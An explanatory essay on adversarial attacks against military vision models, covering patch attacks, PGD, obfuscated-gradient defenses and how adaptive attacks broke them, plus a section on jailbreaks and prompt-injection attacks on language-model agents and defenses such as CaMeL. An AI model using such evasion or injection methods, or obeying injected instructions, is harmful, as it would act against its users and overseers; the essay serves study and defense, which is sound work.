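# Robustness against Adaptive Attackers in Military AI, and Whether Raising Their Costs Is Enough

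## Adversarial inputs, attackers who adapt, and the two claims at issue

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it err. It matters to armed forces because they now use such models to help recognize people, vehicles and aircraft. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an article for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, mentions software that picked out people and objects of interest during operations in Iraq and Syria. Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones increasingly carry software that recognizes and tracks vehicles. Engineers train such models mostly on images that were not designed to mislead them, but an enemy can deliberately change what the models see.

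An image classifier is one of two kinds of model that come up throughout the subject. It takes a whole picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a research collection of very small photographs in ten classes, will return "truck", "frog" or one of eight other labels for any picture. It does not locate or count the objects in the picture.

An object detector returns a list of boxes around the things in a picture, which suits a drone searching open ground. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes one popular detector, YOLOv2, which divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for every cell. Each box has a position and size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any kind) and a score for each class, such as "person". Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold,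 and the software reports only the boxes that score above it.

### From altered pixels to printed patches

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or arranged to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave such inputs their usual name, "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known classifier, labelled correctly, and used an optimizer to find the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a different label of their choosing. They succeeded with every picture they tried. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labels each altered picture "ostrich", though a person can hardly tell it from the original.

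Adversarial changes do far more damage than random noise because an optimizer aims them at a particular model. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced the attacked classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large left the digits barely legible, but about half of the answers were still correct.

Changing pixels requires access to the image file, which an enemy in the field rarely has, so a physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera instead. Thys and colleagues designed a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. They kept the detector's weights fixed and optimized the patch to lower the highest objectness score in the picture. During optimization they randomly rotated and rescaled the patch and added noise to it, so that the design would survive printing and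 filming. In digital tests on photographs of pedestrians, the best patch cut recall (the share of people present that the detector reports) from 100% to 26%. A patch of random noise cut it only to 87%, so most of the drop came from the pattern. For the printed patch, the paper gives no recall figure, only video footage in which the patch "seems to work quite well".

A later roadside test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) separates the effect of the printed pattern from that of the paper. A detector in a slowly moving car scored a person holding a blank sheet above 0.9, but failed to detect the same person when the sheet carried the patch.

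Results from the air are less consistent. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres for car roofs and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The average objectness score fell to between 20% and 34% of its value without the patch on a side street, and to between 21% and 75% in a car park. Strips laid on the ground around the car had worked best in simulation but did worse than the roof patch once printed. A lower score hides a vehicle only if it falls below the operator's threshold.

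Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, report less encouraging results for the attacker. They restricted their designs to colors they had measured on a real printer and to the size of a flat panel on a vehicle. In simulation, the optimized decals raised attack success on detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over a control of the same size, though some models that label each pixel of an image were easier to fool. The team detected no effect with printed decals, but their trial could only put an upper bound of 13.3% on the success rate, which does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation.

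### The budget and the min-max formula

To compare attacks, researchers must set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each color value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a patch, the budget is an area, and the attacker may make any change within it but none elsewhere. The Russian trucks in Newdick's report have stripes over most of their outer surfaces, including wheels and tires, which is far more change than an 8/255 budget allows. Results measured under one budget therefore do not carry over to another.

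Given a budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label.
- $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds to the picture, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all changes within the budget.
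- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label.
- $\max$ means that the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}$ is the average over the whole population of pictures, with their labels, that the model will meet.
- $\min$ means that the defender picks the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

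Setting $\delta$ to zero removes the attacker and leaves ordinary training. In adversarial training, engineers try to solve the whole formula. In each round, they attack the training pictures and then train the model to label the attacked pictures correctly.

The order of moves matters. The defender commits to $\theta$ first, and the attacker chooses $\delta$ afterwards with $\theta$ in view. If the worst-case loss really were small for every picture, no change within the budget would fool the model. For a large network, though, nobody can simply read off the worst change. Researchers search for it, and the standard search is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

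1. Start from a random change within the budget and compute the gradient, which gives, for every color value, the direction (up or down) that increases the loss.
2. Move every color value a small fixed distance in that direction.
3. Set any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value, and repeat from the new picture.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x^{t},\, y;\, \theta)\right)\right)$$

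where $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ rounds, $\nabla_x L$ the gradient, $\mathrm{sgn}$ its sign, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the return to the budget in the third step. (The name speaks of descent because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

An older method takes one step, as large as the budget allows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They also trained a digit classifier against it, which cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained only against large one-step changes had no robustness to PGD, because they had overfitted to the narrow set of pictures that the one-step method produces.

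### Robust accuracy, and what the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The word "tried" matters, as the results of Mądry and colleagues for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8 make plain:

| Attack | Share still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, on the model itself | 56.1% |
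| PGD, 7 steps, on the model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the model itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

An evaluator who had stopped at the one-step attack would have reported 56%. Even 45.8% is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, since a better search might find more errors. By 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had raised the best figure for CIFAR-10 to 74% against a standard set of four attacks. They still call the problem unsolved, as the best ordinary models are nearly 100% accurate on unaltered pictures.

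The last two rows of the table show what happens when the attacker does not have the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Woo and Lee assume this for their roof patches. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. One way around this is transfer, where an attack built on one model also works against another. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes transfer between networks of different design, between different machine-learning techniques, and even between models that do different tasks.

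Attacks vary widely in how well they transfer between models. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered to fool one model on five others, error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. Thys and colleagues acknowledge that their patch transfers poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different design. An army therefore gains some protection by keeping its model secret, but how much depends on what substitute the enemy can build or capture.

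In an adaptive attack, the attacker waits until the defense is fixed, studies how it works and designs an attack around it. Access alone does not make an attack adaptive, since someone who holds every parameter of a model may still run only a stock attack, which the defense happens to stop. The dispute over adaptive attackers is about "evasion", meaning attacks through altered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists evasion separately from "poisoning", in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

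### Who the attacker is, and what the attacker wants

In this vocabulary, the attacker tries to make a model err, and the defender operates the model and wants it to be right. On a battlefield, these roles can differ from the ordinary meanings of the words. In the summer of 2026, Russian crews painted white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over the dark green of their Ural and KAMAZ trucks, apparently to confuse the vision software on Ukrainian drones. The truck's crew is the attacker because it is trying to make the drone's model err, and the drone's operators are the defender, even though they are trying to destroy the truck.

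Newdick says that the effect of the paint is not yet known. Todd Humphreys, quoted in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his University of Texas laboratory, says the paint could work by pushing the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the training images. Nothing in either account suggests that the crews computed a gradient or knew which model they faced. The stripes are still an adversarial input because someone designed them to cause an error.

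Stripes of this kind are meant to hide a real target. If they work, the detector makes a false negative, reporting no truck where there is one. A decoy is meant to cause a false positive, a report of a target where there is none, which draws fire or attention to the wrong place. Alhajjar gives military examples of both errors: an enemy fighter jet that the model labels a bird, and a friendly combat vehicle that an autonomous weapon labels as the enemy's.

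Hiding a truck and creating a decoy differ in difficulty as well as in consequences. To hide a truck, the attacker has to push the scores of all the boxes around it below the threshold, and has to do so in every frame if a single detection is enough to reveal it. A decoy needs only one box above the threshold. A defender who lowers the threshold to catch hidden trucks will also accept more decoys. All the patch experiments described above concern hiding, so their success rates don't show how easily a decoy would work.

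### The two claims

The first claim, which can be called the robustness claim, is this:

> No current defense withstands an attacker who knows how the defense works and designs an attack around it.

Here, a model withstands an attack within a stated budget if its accuracy stays close to its accuracy on unaltered inputs. By that measure, the 74% accuracy reported by Bartoldson and colleagues is a failure, though it is far better than that of an undefended model, which can fall to zero. Most of the evidence for the claim is a long record of defenses that looked strong when published but failed against attacks designed for them.

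The second, the cost claim, comes from military thinking:

> A defense need only make deception cost the attacker more than the attacker gains by it.

This claim is about what is sufficient. Whether any existing defense meets the condition is a separate question. The answer depends on how the costs compare with the gains, and it can differ between a painted truck and a jet.

The two claims use different standards of success, so both could be true. The robustness claim concerns the worst case, under which the defense fails if a capable attacker can reliably find inputs that fool the model, however much they cost to find and however briefly they work. The cost claim concerns the attacker's net gain over time. Suppose stripes hide trucks for a month, until the defender retrains the model to treat stripes as the mark of a hostile vehicle. Newdick raises the possibility of such retraining, since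 nothing else on the battlefield looks like the stripes. The model failed on the first day by the robustness standard, but by the cost standard the result depends on how many trucks the paint saved that month, how many it gave away afterwards, and how much the painting and repainting cost.

The cost standard may still be hard to meet. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts in IEEE Spectrum that an adversarial attack takes significant effort to construct, but argues that this is little reassurance for defense, where systems will face opponents with the time, energy and ability to construct one. The effort may also be small. White paint is cheap, while countering it, according to RNL's note, would take retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Newdick reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, saw the same imbalance,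 in which programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern arrived.

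## How adaptive attacks work and which defenses they have broken

The evidence for the robustness claim comes from researchers who took published defenses and designed an adaptive attack for each. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets two ground rules for such attacks. The attacker only has to respect the threat model, the agreed statement of the attacker's budget and access. The attacker may also change the attack if the designers change the defense.

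Running an old attack on a new defense is a much weaker test than attacking that defense directly, as an experiment with handwritten digits shows. The defense added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it to put attacked pictures there. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, first attacked an unprotected classifier and ran the resulting pictures through the defended one, which caught 98.5% of them. They then ran the same attack directly on the defended classifier, searching for pictures that it would classify as another digit rather than as adversarial. This attack succeeded every time and altered the pictures only about 10% more than the first one had.

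### How a defense can hide the gradient

Projected gradient descent and similar searches work only if following the gradient leads to an input that fools the model. Many defenses make the gradient useless for this, sometimes by accident, but such inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" and describe three kinds, with a way around each.

A gradient is *shattered* when the defense contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker's answer is to approximate the blocked step. The picture still goes through the real defense on the way to an output, but when the attacker computes the gradient, a smooth function stands in for the step that has none. If the step $g$ only cleans the picture up and returns something close to the original, the simplest stand-in is to do nothing at all:

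$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}$ is the current picture. Each step then goes in a slightly wrong direction, but over many steps the search still succeeds.

A gradient is *stochastic* when the defense alters the picture or the network at random on every use, so that a gradient computed once belongs to a version of the model that the attacker will probably never meet again. The remedy is to average over the randomness. With $t$ standing for one random alteration, and $k$ for the number of draws,

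$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

An attack that sampled the defense's random choices ten times per step was enough to break a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. Another defense resizes and pads each picture at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

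Gradients *vanish or explode*, meaning they shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, when the defense passes the picture through a very long chain of computation. An example is a loop $g$ that gradually rebuilds the picture to look more like a natural photograph. Instead of searching over pictures $x$, the attacker then searches over another variable $z$ and sets $x = h(z)$. The attacker chooses $h$ so that the loop leaves its output unchanged, that is, $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The gradient then has to pass only through $h$ and the classifier.

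### A rounding step that protects nothing

A toy model shows how little protection hiding a gradient can give. Its input is a picture with two brightness values, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1. The model computes the score $a - b$ and labels the picture "truck" if the score is above 0.05. The picture (0.57, 0.48) scores 0.09, so it is labeled "truck". The attacker may change each value by up to 0.03, roughly the 8/255 limit used for CIFAR-10. Lowering $a$ to 0.54 and raising $b$ to 0.51 reduces the score to 0.03, so the model no longer labels the picture "truck".

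Now the defender rounds both values to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The original picture becomes (0.6, 0.5), with a score of 0.1, and the answer is still "truck". Changing $a$ from 0.57 to 0.571 doesn't affect the score, because both round to 0.6, and a similarly small change to $b$ doesn't affect it either. The gradient is therefore zero, so a gradient search that starts from this picture never moves, and a careless evaluator records the picture as robust.

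But the altered picture from before, (0.54, 0.51), still works, because it rounds to (0.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 0. The attacker can find it by ignoring the rounding when choosing a direction. The slope of $a - b$ is $+1$ for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$, so the attacker lowers $a$ and raises $b$. The smallest change that succeeds is about 0.02 per value, with or without rounding.

An attacker who cannot see inside the model can also find which way to move the input by taking a bigger step. Moving $a$ alone to 0.54 drops the score from 0.1 to 0, which reveals the direction. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a network that finely rounds its output scores. The network's gradients are useless, but an attacker can still find the direction by comparing the scores of nearby inputs.

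Defenses of this type are still in use. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on AI agents reading web-shop pages that an attacker had tampered with. With JPEG compression as the defense, the agents were right 40.0% of the time when the attacker did not know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise as the defense, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The samples were small (60 pages for the tests where the attacker did not know about the defense), but the drops are far larger than the margins of error.

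### Image defenses, 2017 to 2020

The eleventh-class defense was one of ten detectors, from seven papers, that Carlini and Wagner examined. They tested each against an attacker unaware of the detector, an attacker who knew everything about it, and an attacker who knew the training method but had to practise on a copy. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed even against the unaware attacker. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. Practising on a copy also worked, but it required larger changes to the pictures. Pictures built on a copy of the eleventh-class defense, trained on different digits, fooled the real one 98% of the time.

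One of the detectors relied on a quirk of the digit dataset, in which the border pixels of real images are almost always exactly zero and standard attacks change them. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between natural and attacked CIFAR-10 photographs.

They also found that a tailored attack can fail because it is badly made. A detector that measures the network's uncertainty still caught 60% of the pictures from their first attack. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defense. But the function they were optimizing varied too wildly for gradient descent, and they had to replace it before they could evade the detector.

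Athalye and colleagues followed with a near-complete survey of one conference. They took the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning venue, that argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one in part. For four of the seven, the accuracy under attack compares as follows:

| Defense | Gradient problem | Designers' figure | Adaptive attack |
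|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each color value as a string of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or reassembling the picture | Shattered, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding at random | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture with a generative model | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Accuracy on the other three fell to 0%, 5% and 55%. The color encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which the adaptive attack cut to 30%. That is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in it, and the encoding had weakened that attack.

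By 2020 designers seemed to have learned the lesson. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and to nearly all two years later. They chose thirteen from the leading conferences and got around every one. Five results on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of about 8/255, give an idea of the range:

| Defense | Designers' figure | Stronger attack |
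|---|---|---|
| Silencing all but the largest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Many small networks voting through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Dropping pixels at random and reconstructing them | 35% | 15% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Blending the picture with random others | about 57% | 43.9% |

The last defense added almost nothing, since the underlying model scored 42.5% without it. Adversarially trained detectors kept much more of their accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted they could reduce it much further.

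The designers' own adaptive tests missed so much because they often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without reworking it for the new one, and sometimes stopped too early. For one ensemble of networks, the designers reported 48.4% accuracy under a small budget, using ten search steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and it fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of search, repeated a few times, reduced it to 0%.

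For the per-class detectors, Tramèr and colleagues at first thought the designers had done everything right. But the test attack was flawed because it used its limited budget to fool all the detectors, when it needed to fool only the one for the class the model predicted.

### Language-model defenses in 2025

The same pattern has since appeared in language models, which produce text and increasingly operate other software. Attackers have two main aims. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its makers forbid. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's interests.

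Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses using automated searches and a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against one model trained to resist prompt injections, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, while their attacks succeeded 96% of the time. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

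One exception was PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text. Attacks on it succeeded 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model it protected. But the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack, with success rates of 47% to 81% across the various defenses and 75% with none. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would produce high success rates there as well.

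Other teams have found much the same. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defenses and concluded that fixed tests overstate their robustness, though the paper also proposes a rival defense. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a separate group had already bypassed eight injection defenses, with a success rate above 50% against each.

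### From the record to the claim

The step from this history to "no current defense withstands an informed attacker" needs four premises:

1. When researchers designed attacks for particular defenses, they defeated or badly weakened nearly all of them.
2. The defenses they chose fairly represent those that exist.
3. The researchers had no advantage that the attacker in the claim would lack.
4. The defenses that held up either fall short of the standard or protect something other than the model's judgment.

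The argument is inductive, so it can justify expecting the next defense to fail but can't prove that it will. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while its designer would have to show that no attack works.

The four studies covered 44 defenses, and the attackers evaded or substantially weakened 42. The studies are not fully independent, because Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four, and the results could reflect the skill of a few gifted attackers as much as the weakness of the defenses. However, Tramèr and colleagues published their code and contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses they tested, and every team that replied accepted that the attack worked.

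The attackers do not seem to have picked easy targets. Athalye and colleagues took every defense at one conference that met their criteria, leaving out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Tramèr and colleagues chose their targets, but they required acceptance at a leading conference, looked for variety, and reported on every defense they selected. Publication bias may still favor the attackers because failed attacks make less interesting papers, so a defense that resisted several attempts might leave little trace in the literature.

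Adversarial training is the main exception among image defenses. The two ICLR defenses that held up both used it, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. The defense from Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked images correctly at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training as the defense that holds up in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over from one kind of budget to another, and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. So not every defense collapses, and the robustness claim holds only because it demands more than partial protection. Under the cost claim, the gap between 0% and 47% could matter a great deal.

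The premise about the attacker's advantages is the most open to challenge. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume the attacker has ample computing power, because they are testing whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. An enemy may get fewer attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker had the full query budget. But the automated search in the 2025 results was limited to 800 queries per scenario, and where it succeeded, it needed a median of only 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defense.

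The contest figures show why limiting attempts could help a defender. With one defense in place, 0.4% of submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. Someone still got through, so the defense failed by the robustness standard, but it might still be useful to a defender who could punish each failed attempt. However, this was only one pairing of model and defense, and the success rate rose with several other defenses.

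### Newer defenses that rely on the model

Some recent image defenses have looked strong because the standard tests measured the wrong thing. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines models with spare classes that harmlessly absorb attacked pictures. Automated attack suites such as AutoAttack aim for any answer other than the correct label, so they steer pictures into a spare class and count that as success, although the defender has lost nothing. Measured robustness is therefore too high until someone writes an attack that avoids the spare classes.

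*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defense that held against two adaptive attacks. The defense addresses only attackers who can see the model's output scores but not its internals, and its designers ran the tests themselves. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 had a similar record beforehand. Attacks by independent researchers would provide much better evidence.

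*RAISED* (2026), which presents another recent defense for language models, is more cautious about its results. It tested the defense with an existing adaptive attack, which made no progress in most configurations. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves open whether the defense is robust.

### Restricting what the system can do

Nasr and colleagues did not test "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL, which decide their sequence of actions from the user's request before reading any untrusted material. If a user asks for a summary of an email, for example, the plan is to open the message and summarize it. An instruction in the email to forward the user's files has no effect, because forwarding is not in the plan and the email's text cannot add to it. The attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so testing the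 systems would have revealed little.

This kind of protection does not require the model to recognize an attack. But Nasr and colleagues note that it suits only some tasks and makes the system less useful. Many jobs require an assistant to read something and then decide what to do next. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the summary, even if no forbidden action follows.

Early tests of defenses that don't rely on the model to protect itself are encouraging. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before delivery, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports the two kinds of protection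 separately for one system. The share of injected instructions that the system resisted fell from 94% under fixed attacks to 87% under adaptive ones. A proven limit on who may authorize an action held in all 12 attempts to get past it, but that is a small number of attempts, and the system's designers made them.

As of mid-2026, nobody knew whether the best-known designs would withstand adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as an open question for CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, and sets out a procedure for attacking them with full knowledge of their rules. Such rules can fail if the labels for what is trusted are wrong or, where a person must approve an action, if an attacker talks that person into it.

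In a weapon that recognizes targets, the recognition model's job is to base its answer on an untrusted scene, so no plan made beforehand can settle whether there is a truck in the picture. Ordinary code can only limit what the weapon does with the answer. If a drone's software blocks weapon release outside a fixed area, whatever the model outputs, then a decoy outside that area draws no fire. A decoy inside the area still might, and the restriction doesn't help the model detect a truck painted to evade it.

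## What can count as evidence of robustness: attack suites, tailored attacks and proofs

Nearly every defense broken by an adaptive attack had first passed its designers' own tests. A successful attack proves that a defense has a weakness, but when an attack fails, even careful testers may simply have missed the weakness.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe this in terms of bounds. A model's true robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers can only bracket it:

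$$\text{share with a proof} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{share that survives the attacks tried}$$

Further attacks can only lower the figure on the right, and it takes a proof to raise the one on the left.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

Designers used to choose and tune the attacks on their own defenses, and most relied on PGD or something weaker. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a standard replacement called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with settings that nobody adjusts for the model under test:

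1. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that manages its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops growing steadily, and resumes from the best picture found so far.
2. A second run of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the model switch classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps the ones that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

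The second loss is there because the usual one can go flat. If someone multiplies all of a model's output scores by 1,000, its labels stay the same, but its confidence rises to almost 100% and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In its simplest form, the replacement is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% ordinary accuracy, the usual loss left 79.7% of pictures correct, and the new one left 41.2%.

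Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, all without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where its result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

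### Scoring each picture against the attack that works best on it

Running several attacks raises the question of how to combine their results. Suppose a model labels ten pictures correctly, and an evaluator then tries three attacks on each:

| Attack | Pictures it fools | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| C | 7, 8 | 80% |
| Whichever works on each picture | 1 to 8 | 20% |

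The model's accuracy averages 63% across the three attacks and is 50% under the strongest one. But an attacker with full access can try all three on every picture and keep whichever succeeds, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 20%. AutoAttack calculates robust accuracy this way.

Averaging accuracy across attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.5% accuracy against the first attack in the suite and 35.8% against Square Attack, but 0% against each of the other two. The average is 31%, although an attacker can fool the model on every picture. Reporting accuracy against only the strongest single attack can also overstate robustness, and *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) points out that this error grows with the number of attacks. If each of a hundred attacks fools the model on a different one of a hundred pictures,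 accuracy is 99% against any single attack but 0% against an attacker who can use them all.

DEEPSEC, a testing platform presented at a major security conference, made the averaging mistake. Carlini (2019) criticized this in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*. He also objected that the platform tested defenses with attacks built on undefended models, and that errors in its attack code made the attacks much too weak.

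Scoring picture by picture assumes that the attacker can choose a different attack for each picture. An army that paints all its trucks in a single pattern can't do that, so its success rate may be closer to that of attack A or B alone. However, the defender doesn't know beforehand which pattern the enemy will choose.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks published image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with fixed limits for each dataset on how much the attack may change an image. Croce and colleagues run the attacks themselves and offer most of the models for download so that others can test them further. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

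The leaderboard excludes classifiers with any of these features:

- Their gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs.
- They make random choices while classifying. The same picture may then receive different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy needs another definition.
- They run an optimization loop while classifying.

These features produce the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues exclude defenses with these features because no standard test works reliably on them. They accept that this may bias the ranking and promise to relax the rules if a reliable test appears. The leaderboard therefore provides no information about many of the designs that adaptive attacks have broken, and exclusion from it does not prove that a defense is weak.

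Within these limits, a fixed suite allows comparisons between models from different laboratories, takes no more computation than the tests designers were already running, and catches careless claims without anyone having to study the defense. Some researchers still trim the suite to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and cuts the search from 100 steps to 40, which makes its accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. The difference matters little within the paper, which tests every model the same way, but mixing its results with the leaderboard's could reorder closely ranked models.

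A fixed suite can also miss weaknesses in models that follow all the rules. One defense had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, which should not happen if the gradients are useful. When they reran Square Attack from 30 random starting points, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard has a column for lower accuracies found by outsiders.

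The other danger is that designers will learn to beat the suite. A defense can also beat it by accident, as the models with spare classes did. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, mentions a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defense models. Standard attacks on language models have similar gaps. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) used an attack tailored to the model's architecture to break a defense that had resisted nearly all the standard ones. A good score on a suite is a reason to begin adaptive testing, and Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to do it.

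### Signs of a bad test

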